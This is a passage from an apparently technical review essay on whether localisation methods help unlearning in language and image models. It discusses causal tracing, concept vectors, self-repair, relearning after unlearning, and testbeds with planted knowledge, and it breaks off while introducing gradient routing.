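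The results also differed among the three models. In Gemma-2-9B, probes found about as little of the original knowledge when the team trained all the weights, all the MLPs or random MLPs as when it trained the lookup layers. When the team edited CounterFact facts in four successive batches, edits to random components did better on reworded prompts than edits to the lookup layers.

The multiple-choice results were more consistent. In both the sports and the CounterFact editing tasks, edits at the lookup layers beat every other choice of what to train, including random MLPs, a control for whether training any MLP would work as well. The researchers tuned the training settings separately for causal tracing, fact lookup and unlocalised training, then reused them for the other choices. Random MLPs got the settings tuned for fact lookup, which may not have suited them.

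Causal tracing also selected components from both the lookup and extraction stages, so it did not simply find the wrong ones. For one set of 16 CounterFact facts, its selection contained 36 percent of the weights in the lookup layers and 30 percent of those in the extraction MLPs, though these proportions varied between models. Attribution patching was more lopsided, with 9 percent of the lookup weights and 60 percent of the extraction weights.

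Guo and colleagues' results and those from GPT-J can both be right, because the two studies tested different things. Hase and colleagues tested whether a higher tracing score for a fact predicts a more successful edit of that fact, and found that it did not. Guo and colleagues compared groups of components and found that one group gave more durable changes on average. They did not give each fact a lookup score and check it against the outcome for that fact, so we do not yet know whether such a score would predict the success of individual edits.

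### Tracing before training

More recently, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Identity Lives*, used tracing to choose weights for unlearning facts about particular people in models that read both images and text. They showed the model a different person's face, restored activity from the original run, and found the strongest MLP effects in layers 7 to 12 of LLaVA-1.5-7B.

Besides tracing, they copied weights from a model that had learned about these people into one that had not. Copying only the MLP weights transferred about 80 percent of what copying both MLP and attention weights did, while copying only the attention weights transferred 58 percent. Adding another MLP layer helped most in layers 8 to 15, which overlap with the traced range. Two quite different tests therefore pointed to similar layers, and the copying test concerns the weights themselves, which unlearning has to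 change.

Ko and colleagues then confined unlearning to the MLP layers with the highest tracing scores. In a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, correct answers fell from 84 to 36 percent for the people to be forgotten and from 83.4 to 74.9 percent for other people. Without the restriction, the same forgetting method left accuracy at 60 percent for the people to be forgotten and 73.5 percent for others. But the restricted version also trained the model to keep describing hair, clothing and backgrounds correctly, so these figures do not isolate the effect of choosing layers. The researchers report separately that restricting the layers reduced collateral damage.

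Any map from before training may also go out of date as the weights change. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked which components mattered for a task while they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. At each step they measured how much the output changed when they intervened on each connection between components, and added up the differences from the original model:

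circuit distance = sum over all connections of |effect now − effect before training|

The important components shifted substantially, even on a task the model already performed with more than 85 percent accuracy. Attention changed much more than the MLPs. Chen and colleagues conclude that localised editing and unlearning have seemed to work because they mostly target factual knowledge in MLPs, where localisation stays accurate for longer.

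That would fit the success of the lookup layers, which are all MLPs. But it can't be the whole explanation, because those layers also beat random MLPs on multiple-choice questions. Chen and colleagues mostly trained models to get better at a task, and the components may move differently when training makes a model worse at one.

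## Removing the parameters of a concept, and whether the concept returns

Most of the experiments on stored facts judged an edit by the model's answers. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) also examined the weights. They found small parts of two language models that matter for single concepts, such as Harry Potter or the Olympic Games, and measured how standard unlearning changed them. Methods based on further training left these parts almost unchanged, even when the model's answers about the concept changed greatly.

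### Finding a concept in the weights

The second half of each MLP holds thousands of lists of numbers, called vectors. As the model reads a text, it multiplies each vector by an activation, which depends on the text, and adds up the results:

MLP output = (activation 1 × vector 1) + (activation 2 × vector 2) + …

Some vectors in the model's weights mainly raise the scores of words on one subject. Hong and colleagues call these concept vectors. Researchers can list the words whose scores a vector raises most. For one concept vector in layer 20 of LLaMA 2 7B, the top entries include "Harry", "wand", "Ministry" and "Hog".

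LLaMA and the second model, OLMo 7B, each have 352,256 such vectors. The team used a simple score to discard 30 percent of them, then had GPT-4 rate how clearly the top 200 words of each remaining vector related to one subject. They checked the best-rated vectors by hand, which left 130 candidates in LLaMA and 245 in OLMo.

The last check was a kind of ablation. The team added random noise to one vector, left the other weights unchanged, and asked the model ten questions about that vector's concept and others about five different concepts. They kept the vector only if the answers about its own concept changed much more than the answers about the other five. This left 105 vectors in LLaMA and 180 in OLMo.

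### One damaged vector and ten kinds of unlearning

Hong and colleagues then compared damaging the concept vector with ten variants of unlearning. The table shows some of the results for LLaMA. The first column gives the overlap between the vector's top 200 words before and after each method was applied. The other two give BLEU scores, which measure how much wording the model's new answers share with its original ones, where 1 means identical.

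| Method | Top words kept | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference (training away from texts about the concept) | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| DPO (training to prefer text about something else) | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| MEMIT (editing facts in four MLP layers) | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Damaging the concept vector | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.95 |

Damaging one vector would have underestimated both the intended loss and the collateral damage from unlearning. With every unlearning variant, answers about the concept scored below 0.25 and answers about other concepts scored below 0.4. The pattern was the same in OLMo. One vector is less than 0.001 percent of the model's weights and probably holds only part of the concept, while the unlearning methods changed much more of the model. The results are averages, so they don't show whether the concepts most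 damaged by the noise were also the easiest to unlearn.

BLEU probably exaggerates the contrast. A model trained further may give a correct answer in new words and score poorly, while a model with one altered vector will usually repeat its old answer exactly.

The selectivity of the damage also came partly from how the vectors were chosen. The team kept only vectors for which noise hurt answers about the concept and spared other answers, then measured the result with the same kind of noise and the same questions. On text completion, which was not used in the selection, the damaged LLaMA scored 0.62, a smaller loss than on the questions. The paper is also inconsistent about how the damage was done. One appendix describes noise alone, but according to another, the main experiments added further training, which improved the results somewhat.

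### Losing a vector or losing its use

A concept vector's contribution to the output is the vector multiplied by its activation. Adding noise ruins the vector itself. Unlearning can leave the vector intact and lower its activation, or change another part of the model to cancel that contribution. The model's answer may be equally wrong in all three cases.

Hong and colleagues measured the activations of ten concept vectors while LLaMA answered questions about those concepts. The average was 2.50 in the original model, 1.42 after unlearning with DPO, and 2.14 after unlearning with gradient difference. Yet gradient difference changed the answers slightly more than DPO did in the main comparison. Lower activation therefore can't explain the whole loss, so other parts of the model must have contributed.

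The team also tried prompts designed to get around unlearning, and most of them raised the activations again, to as much as 2.92 after DPO. These prompts also raised activations in the original model, to as much as 4.02, so the increase was not specific to unlearned models. The models' answers are better evidence. When the team damaged the concept vectors in LLaMA, the prompts recovered almost none of the original answers, while answers about other concepts still scored 0.7 to 0.8. The prompts recovered far more from fine-tuned models that kept as much of their other knowledge. But the vectors for the ten concepts tested held an unusually large share of the knowledge, and in OLMo, MEMIT, which alters about 44,000 vectors, did better than damaging a single vector.

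Sample answers suggest that the two methods also impair the model differently. LLaMA replied fluently that Mario has no brother after unlearning with gradient difference, but produced a string of repeated letters after noise was added to its Mario vector. The noise replaces the old vector with a random one, so some of the deficit may be the interference that Li and Janson call spoofing.

Knowledge can survive in a network without affecting its output. Many networks contain units that output zero unless their input exceeds a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a unit receives 3 when a feature is present and 1 when it is absent. If training lowers both inputs by 4, they become −1 and −3, and the output is zero in both cases. The difference of 2 remains, and raising the inputs again would make it show in the output. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) reports this kind of suppression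 and says that restoring a single stored number partly reversed it. The paper warns that its model is small and that unlearning in language models may work differently.

*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) found that most of the approximate unlearning methods it examined left information that researchers could restore from the middle layers. Removing that information from the weights is harder when one vector contributes to several concepts. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues therefore split MLP vectors into simpler features and edit only those that belong to the target concept.

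### Compensation within a single run

An ablation can understate what a component does, because later components may compensate for the loss during the same run. Researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated the layers of Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model, one at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. For the middle layers, these changes together made up for about 70 percent of the loss.

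Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads:

self-repair = change in the answer's score − change in the head's own contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 points to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3 points. Across several families of models and on ordinary text, self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30 percent of it came from a normalization step, which divides the model's running total by its overall size. Removing a head tends to shrink the total, and dividing by a smaller size magnifies what is left.

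In a well-studied task, the small language model GPT-2 should complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads produce much of the model's preference for "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that ablating all three changes the gap between the two names' scores, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

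The figure of 0.28 is a poor measure of what the three heads do in the intact model. But it correctly predicts the effect of permanently setting their output weights to zero, because the backups would compensate then too. The prediction becomes unreliable if unlearning also weakens the backups, or if later training strengthens them.

Gong and colleagues find backups by ablating each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the three main heads already off, and looking for heads whose ablation has a larger effect the second time. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. They also prove that measurements of single components in an intact model cannot always distinguish an idle backup from an irrelevant component. Researchers could use this method to find what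 else to switch off if they wanted to imitate both Wada injections.

Self-repair can occur without a backup. Suppose one component adds 10 points to an answer's score and a later one always subtracts 70 percent of what the first adds. Ablating the first component removes its 10 points and also the second component's subtraction of 7, so the score falls by only 3. The model contains no second source of the answer, even though the small drop makes it look as if something compensated for the other 7 points.

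Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally works like this. They had four models judge statements true or false, found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict, and altered those neurons' signal in steps. A backup that switches on should do nothing new until the signal is weak enough. Instead, the contribution of most later components changed roughly in a straight line:

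contribution = fixed part + slope × remaining signal

Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those worked against the main neurons. Past a certain point, many of them began to push toward the correct verdict, so the theory is also consistent with heads that look like backups when the main heads are turned off. Ahmad and colleagues tested the theory mainly on this one task.

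They also show why zero can be a misleading replacement value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 for a true statement and 3 for its false counterpart, so the neutral value is 4. Setting the neuron to zero moves it far past 3, which gives the model a stronger signal of falsehood than any false statement would. The model then appears to have a severe deficit on the true statement, but the same ablation may strengthen the correct answer on the false one.

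### Pruned concepts that came back

Training allows a much slower kind of compensation, in which the weights themselves change. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied it in three small models trained to label the names of people, places and organisations. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and trained the models on the same task again. The table shows their accuracy as an F1 score, which penalises both missed names and false alarms:

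| | Before | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, chosen neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, chosen neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

After pruning, DistilBERT lost nearly everything, then regained almost all of it within two epochs (passes through the training data) of retraining. The concept also partly moved to earlier layers. Before pruning, the neurons most responsive to place names were concentrated in the last layer, and after retraining they were most common two layers earlier. The neurons that took over the concept had often responded to related words before. For example, one that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" came to respond to "Damascus" and "Maltese" as well.

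The experiment clearly shows a function returning after its original neurons were removed, but it is weaker evidence that traces of the concept survived. The retraining data contained labelled place names, and the models had needed only three epochs to learn the task originally. A fair comparison would train a model of the same reduced size that had never learned the task for the same two epochs.

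The random control also suggests that the neurons were poorly chosen. In DistilGPT2, pruning random neurons did over four times as much damage as pruning the supposedly important ones. Half of a model's neurons is also a very large lesion, and DistilBERT lost its ability to label names in general, not just place names.

### How quickly unlearned knowledge returns

Later studies tested models that had undergone unlearning instead of pruning. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied six main methods to the model Yi-6B. At its strongest setting, one method lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9 to 66.2 percent. A single pass of training on that set brought accuracy back to about 77 percent. Training on other text also restored accuracy, but more slowly. Xu and colleagues classify each result by whether the loss can be reversed and whether performance on the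 retain set also falls. They found it very hard to cause a permanent loss confined to the forget set, and they describe the one case they found as only seemingly irreversible.

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) used three methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from a 7-billion-weight model. Further training restored nearly all of the lost performance within 200 steps, though less returned with the paper's own method when the training text was unrelated to the subject. Developers who still controlled the model could lower performance again by reapplying the unlearning update.

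*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that training on text about other people or things can bring back unlearned knowledge if its sentence structure is similar to that of the unlearned text. This similarity can matter more than a shared topic. An earlier benchmark had suggested that knowledge returns most readily when the new text covers the same topic.

If a concept returns after training on the forget set, the model may not have retained it, because the same training would also teach a model that had never known the material. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) therefore included a comparison model trained only on the retain set. It trained each model on a tenth of the forget set and measured how readily the model completed an answer from its first few words. The comparison model's score stayed low throughout, so this training taught it little. Most unlearned models' scores rose more, but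 one version's stayed close to the comparison model's.

*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) used a similar control for networks that store facts as links between entities. It gave the unlearned network and one retrained without the facts the same later training, which contained none of those facts. The part of the return that suggests surviving knowledge is then

excess return = unlearned model's score after training − comparison model's score after the same training

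In a hypothetical example, if the unlearned model rises from 5 to 60 percent and the comparison model rises from 5 to 50 percent, the excess is 10 points, and most of the apparent return is new learning. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem differently in their relearning test, by retraining the model on some athletes and testing it on others.

### When to measure the outcome

The DistilBERT result shows that it can matter a great deal when the model is measured. Ablating the same neurons would also have given 0.034, which would have exactly predicted the result immediately after pruning but been almost completely wrong two epochs later.

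Patients change after surgery too. The Montreal patient with severe amnesia later recovered, but the man in the Georgia report still had not recovered after three years. Surgical teams therefore usually state when they assessed the outcome, often six months or a year after the operation.

A network changes only when someone trains it, so its follow-up time has to be stated as an amount of training, such as 200 steps, along with the kind of text and the training settings. A score taken immediately after unlearning is still useful if nobody will train the model again, but a later score matters more if others can download and adapt it. In that case, several measurements during the further training are better than one, since two methods may reach the same final score at very different speeds.

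## Knowledge planted in known weights

If unlearning aimed at one component fails, the knowledge may have been stored elsewhere, or the method may have been unable to remove it from that component. Researchers cannot tell which happened unless they know where the knowledge was stored. Several teams have therefore trained models to store new information in weights chosen beforehand.

### Why agreement between methods is not enough

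Two localisation methods may make the same mistake, so Boglioni and colleagues call it circular to check one against the other, although this would be easier.

In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of choosing half of an image-recognition network's weights for unlearning one class of images, such as cats. One way ranks weights by their gradient, which measures how much a small change in each weight would alter the network's error on those images. The other uses a related statistic, also computed from gradients. Of all the weights in either selection, 83 to 94 percent were in both, which would have reassured a researcher who checked one against the other. Yet after unlearning with either selection, the class was as easy to recover from inside the network as after unlearning with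 a random half of the weights.

To avoid this problem, researchers can plant knowledge in weights they choose. They freeze the other weights and train the model on new information, so whatever it learns from that information must be stored in the chosen weights. Clinicians cannot do this, because they cannot control where a patient stores a memory.

### Finding planted sentences

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, built two tests. For the first, they collected 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after their models' training data ended, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they made a separate copy of the model, chose 1 percent of its MLP vectors at random, each belonging to one neuron, and trained only those vectors until the copy had almost memorised the sentence. They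 then tested whether a localisation method could identify the neurons whose vectors they had trained.

recall = planted neurons that the method named ÷ all planted neurons

The second test used passages the models had memorised during their original training. Given the first 32 tokens, the Pythia models could reproduce the next 48 almost perfectly. Nobody knows where a model stores these passages, so the team switched off the neurons each method picked for a passage and measured how much accuracy the model lost on that passage and on other memorised ones.

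The table shows both tests for Pythia 2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion weights. In the planting test, each method selected as many neurons as the team had planted. In the second test, the team switched off 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the lowest. The losses from that test are in percentage points.

| Method | Planted neurons found | Loss on the target passage | Loss on other passages |
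|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete (learns a group of neurons) | 34.3% | 53.2 | 10.5 |
| Slimming (learns a group of neurons) | 37.0% | 45.1 | 7.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.6% | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| Ablating each neuron in turn | 10.6% | 25.9 | 2.5 |
| Size of activation | 7.8% | 25.5 | 6.1 |
| Random choice | 1.0% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

All five methods found far more planted neurons than random choice did, though even the best missed most of them. The two tests ranked the methods similarly in all the models. Their agreement makes the second test more credible, since by itself it is slightly circular because it uses ablation to judge methods that partly rely on ablation. Chang and colleagues switched neurons off instead of retraining them because training can produce the desired answer from the wrong place, as ROME did, while switching off a neuron can only remove what it contributes.

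Ablating each neuron in turn and ranking them by the resulting damage was a surprisingly poor way to choose a group to remove. Removing the neurons chosen by the two methods that learn a whole group at once did almost twice as much damage to the target passage. The effects of single neurons do not simply add up, perhaps because some neurons back each other up, as the attention heads in GPT-2 did. To forecast the effect of removing a group, researchers would therefore need to ablate the whole group together.

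Low recall can have causes other than a faulty localisation method. Most of the neurons that the model needs to read the prompt and produce the sentence contain nothing that the team planted, but ablating one of them can also destroy the answer. Some of the trained vectors may also contribute nothing to the answer. Chang and colleagues tried to reduce this second problem by planting each sentence in only 0.1 percent of the vectors, so that the model was more likely to need them all. Single-neuron ablation then found 16.5 percent of the planted neurons in Pythia 2.8B, even though the smaller target made a correct random guess ten times less likely.

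Related passages also seem to share neurons. Switching off the neurons that Hard Concrete had selected for one mailing address in GPT2-XL also lowered the model's accuracy on other addresses. The same happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The method may have been imprecise, or the model may use the same neurons for similar texts, in which case no choice of neurons would remove one passage without affecting the others.

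### Unlearning in the right place and the wrong place

Chang and colleagues did not try unlearning, but Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) did. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, they tried to make two models forget a tenth of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors and keep the rest. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and OLMo 2 with 7 billion.

They first taught the models about all the authors, then used each of three localisation methods to select the 10 percent of MLP vectors most relevant to the forget set. They ran the same unlearning procedure on each selection and on a random 10 percent.

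A single score after unlearning would have been hard to interpret, because a method can usually forget more by damaging more. The team therefore blended the weights of the unlearned model with those of the original in 21 different proportions. For each blend they measured how strongly the model still held the answers:

extraction strength = 1 − share of the answer the model has to see before it completes the rest correctly

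If a model needs the first two words of a ten-word answer to produce the rest, its extraction strength is about 0.8. Plotting forgetting against retention for all the blends gives a curve, and a larger area under it means a better trade-off. In Llama, the random vectors scored 0.529 and the three localisation methods scored between 0.491 and 0.525. In OLMo, the random vectors scored 0.582 and the localisation methods scored between 0.508 and 0.542.

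The random vectors also did better on a second measure, the quality of forgetting once the model had lost 5 percent of its general usefulness. In follow-up experiments on Llama, the team retested one of the three methods, WAGLE, with a smaller share of vectors, with another unlearning procedure, and with single weights selected instead of vectors. WAGLE sometimes beat random choice very slightly on the area but always did worse on the second measure.

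To reach nearly complete forgetting, the team had to train randomly chosen vectors with steps up to six times as large as those used for the vectors the localisation methods selected. This suggests that the selected vectors had more influence on the answers. But training them did not give a better balance between what the model lost and what it kept.

These methods might have failed only because they missed the right vectors. Lee and colleagues therefore planted the knowledge themselves. They trained each model on the retain set, then picked a random 10 percent of the vectors and trained only those on the forget set. Next they unlearned the forget set by changing either those vectors or the same number chosen at random from the rest. The table shows the area for four unlearning methods, averaged over five repetitions. WGA and NPO make the original answers less likely, DPO trains the model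 to prefer replies such as "I don't know", and RMU scrambles the activations that the forget set produces.

| Method | Llama, random vectors | Llama, true vectors | OLMo, random vectors | OLMo, true vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

Knowing the location did not visibly help. Across both measures, both models and all four methods, the true vectors did better in 9 of 16 comparisons, about what we would expect by chance, and every p-value was above 0.3.

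The experiment could have missed a real difference, but the average areas never differed by more than 0.007, whereas one of the localisation methods had fallen 0.074 short of random choice. Any benefit it missed is therefore probably small, at least on this measure. An equivalence test would be a more direct way to check whether the difference lies within a margin that the researchers fixed in advance.

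Suppose a researcher ablated the true vectors by temporarily restoring their old values. This would recover exactly the model that had never learned the forget set, because the team changed only those vectors when it planted the knowledge. Doing the same to the random vectors would have no effect. The test would locate the knowledge perfectly, but it would not have predicted which vectors were better for unlearning.

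It also shows that the scores are weak evidence of erasure. When the team changed only the random vectors, the model stopped giving the answers even though the vectors that had learned the forget set were unchanged. Other vectors must have offset or overridden them.

In a further experiment on Llama, the team directly trained each layer's MLP output to match that of the model before the planting. Even then, changing the random vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the true ones. The true vectors had no clear advantage with invented personal records either (0.482 against 0.473, p = 0.44).

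### Personal details in scattered weights

Boglioni and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about localisation with their testbed, LACUNA. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and assigned each group its own 5 percent of a model's weights. These were individual weights chosen at random, not whole vectors, and no two groups shared any. The team then continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on a mixture of ordinary text and text about these people. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change any weight. When each group had only 1 or 2 percent of the weights, neither model memorised enough to be useful.

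Three groups supplied the forget set and the other three the retain set, so the details to lose and the details to keep were in different weights. The team could then measure whether an unlearning method changed the right ones:

localisation score = chance that a random weight from the forget groups ranks above a random weight from elsewhere

Weights can be ranked by how far unlearning moved them. Suppose it moved three weights in the forget groups by 5, 4 and 1, and two other weights by 3 and 2. Pairing each forget-group weight with each of the others gives six pairs. The forget-group weight moved further in four of them, so the score is 4/6, or 0.67. A method that ignores the planted location scores about 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The team tried several rankings, including one based on whether each weight moved back toward its value before planting, and counted each method's best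 result.

They tested three standard methods. AlphaEdit edits MLP layers that earlier research had identified by causal tracing, MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to change, and SimNPO lowers the probability of the unwanted answers without choosing a location. They also built an "oracle", which is given the true location and changes only those weights. It uses gradient difference, a simple method that trains the model to do worse on the forget set and better on the retain set. The table shows the smaller model's results for unlearning email addresses. The last two columns give the percentage of tokens in its answers that were still correct.

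| Method | Localisation score | Email addresses to forget | Details to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100.0 |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 |

The oracle's localisation score is high because the team allowed it to change only the right weights. The score of 0.500 for AlphaEdit and MemFlex is also less informative than it seems. The planted weights were spread evenly through the model, so a method that edits whole matrices would score about 0.5 whichever layer it chose. The scores were no better when the team measured them within the edited components, but these methods do not pick out scattered individual weights. Masks made of whole attention heads and MLP neurons would test them more fairly, and in preliminary tests the models memorised about as much when the team planted details that way.

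A good output score is weak evidence that a method has located the knowledge. In the larger model, MemFlex reduced token accuracy on the email addresses to 1.6 percent, the same as the oracle, but its localisation score was still 0.500.

To test how well the forgetting lasted, the team trained the unlearned models further on other people's details, then asked about the 100 people in the forget set and counted how many had their details revealed at least once in 200 attempts. Many email addresses came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and fewest after the oracle. Phone and driving licence numbers stayed hidden as well after SimNPO as after the oracle.

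Boglioni and colleagues take the email result as a sign that precise unlearning erases knowledge rather than hiding it. But the localisation scores were nearly the same for every kind of detail. Across both models, SimNPO scored between 0.512 and 0.516, and the oracle between 0.910 and 0.915. Precision therefore can't by itself explain why the oracle had an advantage with email addresses and none with numbers. In one case, phone numbers in the larger model, nothing came back after MemFlex, even though its localisation score was at chance level.

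The oracle's clearest advantage was that it did less collateral damage. In the larger model, SimNPO lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 25 to 31 percentage points, depending on which details it was meant to remove. The oracle never lowered the score by more than 1.5 points.

### A comparison that changes two things at once

The oracle and SimNPO differ in more than location. They train the model in different ways, and the oracle may change only about 15 percent of the eligible weights. To separate these effects, researchers would need to fill in the rest of this table:

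| Training method | True weights | Equally many random weights | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | Tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| SimNPO | Not tested | Not tested | Tested |

Boglioni and colleagues do not report the most important control, which is gradient difference applied to randomly chosen weights. If it protected general knowledge and kept the unlearned knowledge from resurfacing as well as the oracle did, the oracle's benefit would come from the training method or from changing fewer weights. If it did worse, location would be the likely reason. Without this control, their results do not show that knowing the location caused the oracle's success.

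WGA is the nearest substitute in Lee and colleagues' experiments because it also makes the forget set less likely. With WGA, the true vectors scored 0.007 higher than random ones in Llama and 0.004 lower in OLMo. These differences make it doubtful that the oracle's good balance of forgetting and retention depended on its location. WGA is an imperfect match, though, because the oracle also trained on the retain set.

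Boglioni and colleagues cite that study as evidence about parameters chosen by localisation techniques. Its second experiment challenges them more seriously because it used the true vectors, so poor localisation cannot explain the result.

Lee's team did not measure whether the answers resurface when the model is trained again. They scored the model, and blends of it with the original, only immediately after unlearning. If the original vectors are intact and others offset them, later training might disturb the balance and let the answers return. Changing the true vectors might then produce a more lasting loss than changing random ones, even though both scored equally well at first. This would reconcile the two studies, but nobody has yet compared true and random weights in the same model after further training.

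The size of the planted units could also matter. Lee's team planted knowledge in whole vectors, whereas in LACUNA every vector contains a few weights from each group. Changing the other weights in the same vector may offset the planted ones even more easily, which would make knowing their location less useful. Or scattering the weights may mix the forget set more closely with other knowledge, which would make precision more important for avoiding damage to that knowledge. The existing results cannot distinguish these possibilities.

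Both studies also spread the planted knowledge through all the layers they used, so the random weights were in the same layers as the true ones. They therefore tested whether it matters which weights an unlearning method changes within a layer, but hardly tested whether it matters which layer it changes. The advantage that Guo and colleagues found for the early layers where a model looks up facts could be real even if it doesn't matter exactly which vectors are changed within those layers.

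### Gains from localised updates in image classifiers

The strongest claim in favour of localisation comes from a different kind of model, the image classifier. *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues, 2025) builds on research into where a network memorises particular training examples. Its method identifies the parameters that matter most for the examples it should forget, then trains only those parameters on the data it should keep. On several datasets and forget sets, it balanced unlearning and accuracy better than earlier methods. This way of choosing parameters also worked well with other unlearning algorithms, which suggests that the choice itself contributed to the improvement.

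Beating other localisation methods is not enough to prove this, because those methods can do worse than random choice, as all three did in Lee's first experiment. Habbati and colleagues made the stricter comparison for SalUn, a widely used method that picks the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set. They trained a network on ten classes of images, then made it forget one class at a time by training it on wrong labels, varying only which weights could change.

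In every version, the network completely stopped giving the forgotten label. The team then tried to recover the class from the network's internal activations. They averaged the activations for five images of the class and checked whether those for other images of it were close to that average. This succeeded for 93.2 percent of the images after SalUn, 93.9 percent after changing random weights, and 93.6 percent after changing all the weights, compared with 41.5 percent for a network trained without the class.

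The three versions passed an equivalence test for recovery with a margin of 5 percentage points (p < 0.001). On a harder dataset with 100 classes, the recovery results were too noisy to show whether the versions were equivalent, but the versions were also equivalent in another test, of their activations.

Their explanation is that about 92 percent of the gradient's squared size lay in the last part of the network before the team chose which weights to change. Training therefore mostly changed the same late layers, whichever half of the weights the team picked. SalUn's selection was also barely specific to the class. The weights it chose for one class overlapped with those it chose for another about as much as with weights chosen from the data to be kept.

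This is good evidence against SalUn's choice of weights, but weaker evidence against localisation in general. All three versions left the class almost completely recoverable. The choice of weights can make a difference only if the training method can erase something, and training on wrong labels will not erase much from the activations if it mainly changes the final answer.

The findings of Torkzadehmahani and colleagues are therefore compatible with these. They trained the chosen parameters on the data to keep rather than on false labels, and judged success by unlearning measures and test accuracy rather than by how easily someone could recover a class from the activations. Whether their choice of parameters would make forgetting more durable in a language model is a separate question.

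### From planted to naturally learned knowledge

In ordinary training, all the weights can change, and nothing forces a fact into a small set of them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their planting experiment may not generalise to models trained this way. They chose 10 percent of the vectors partly because the models could then learn the forget set about as well as with all their weights. Their first experiment is closer to ordinary learning, since any of the weights could change as the models learned about the authors, but nobody knows where those models stored what they learned.

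Naturally memorised text seems to be spread out. Chang and colleagues switched off about 300 neurons in GPT2-XL, either spread over 47 layers or all in a single layer. Spreading them out usually erased a passage much more effectively. The exception was one of the lowest layers, where switching off neurons also damaged every other passage. If a fact depends on many layers and shares its neurons with similar facts, it may have no small region like the one researchers create by planting knowledge.

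Planting also makes some problems easier than they would be in practice. In LACUNA, the forget set and the retain set were placed in separate weights, so changing only the forget set's weights was less likely to destroy the retain set. The team also had the models forget one kind of detail and keep another, such as email addresses and licence numbers, because some methods did badly when both sets contained the same kind. A developer who has to remove one person's address and keep everyone else's would have neither advantage.

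Negative results with planted knowledge are therefore easier to apply to knowledge a model learned by itself than positive ones are. If an unlearning method gains nothing from knowing exactly where confined knowledge is, an approximate map of more widely spread knowledge is unlikely to help it. This reasoning applies only to the choice of weights within layers and to the outcomes the experiment measured. A success with planted knowledge, such as the oracle's, shows what may be possible when knowledge is confined, but it doesn't show that knowledge a model learned by itself has an equally precise location.

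Planted facts can help researchers judge unlearning without assuming where the facts were stored. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) describes a model that learns invented facts and a twin that goes through the same training without them. After unlearning, researchers can compare the first model's answers with the twin's. The twin serves as the standard, as the comparison models do in the relearning studies.

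## Models trained to keep a subject separate

In the planting experiments, researchers put a few invented facts into chosen weights. Some researchers do the same with a whole subject during pretraining, so that they can later remove the subject by deleting those weights. These models are designed so that the weights researchers ablate are the same ones they delete.

### Sending a subject to reserved weights

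Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, limited which weights each piece of text could change during training, so that chosen material mainly altered a chosen part of the network. They measured the result by the model's loss:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

A rise of 0.4 means that this probability typically falls by about a third, since e^(−0.4) ≈ 0.67.

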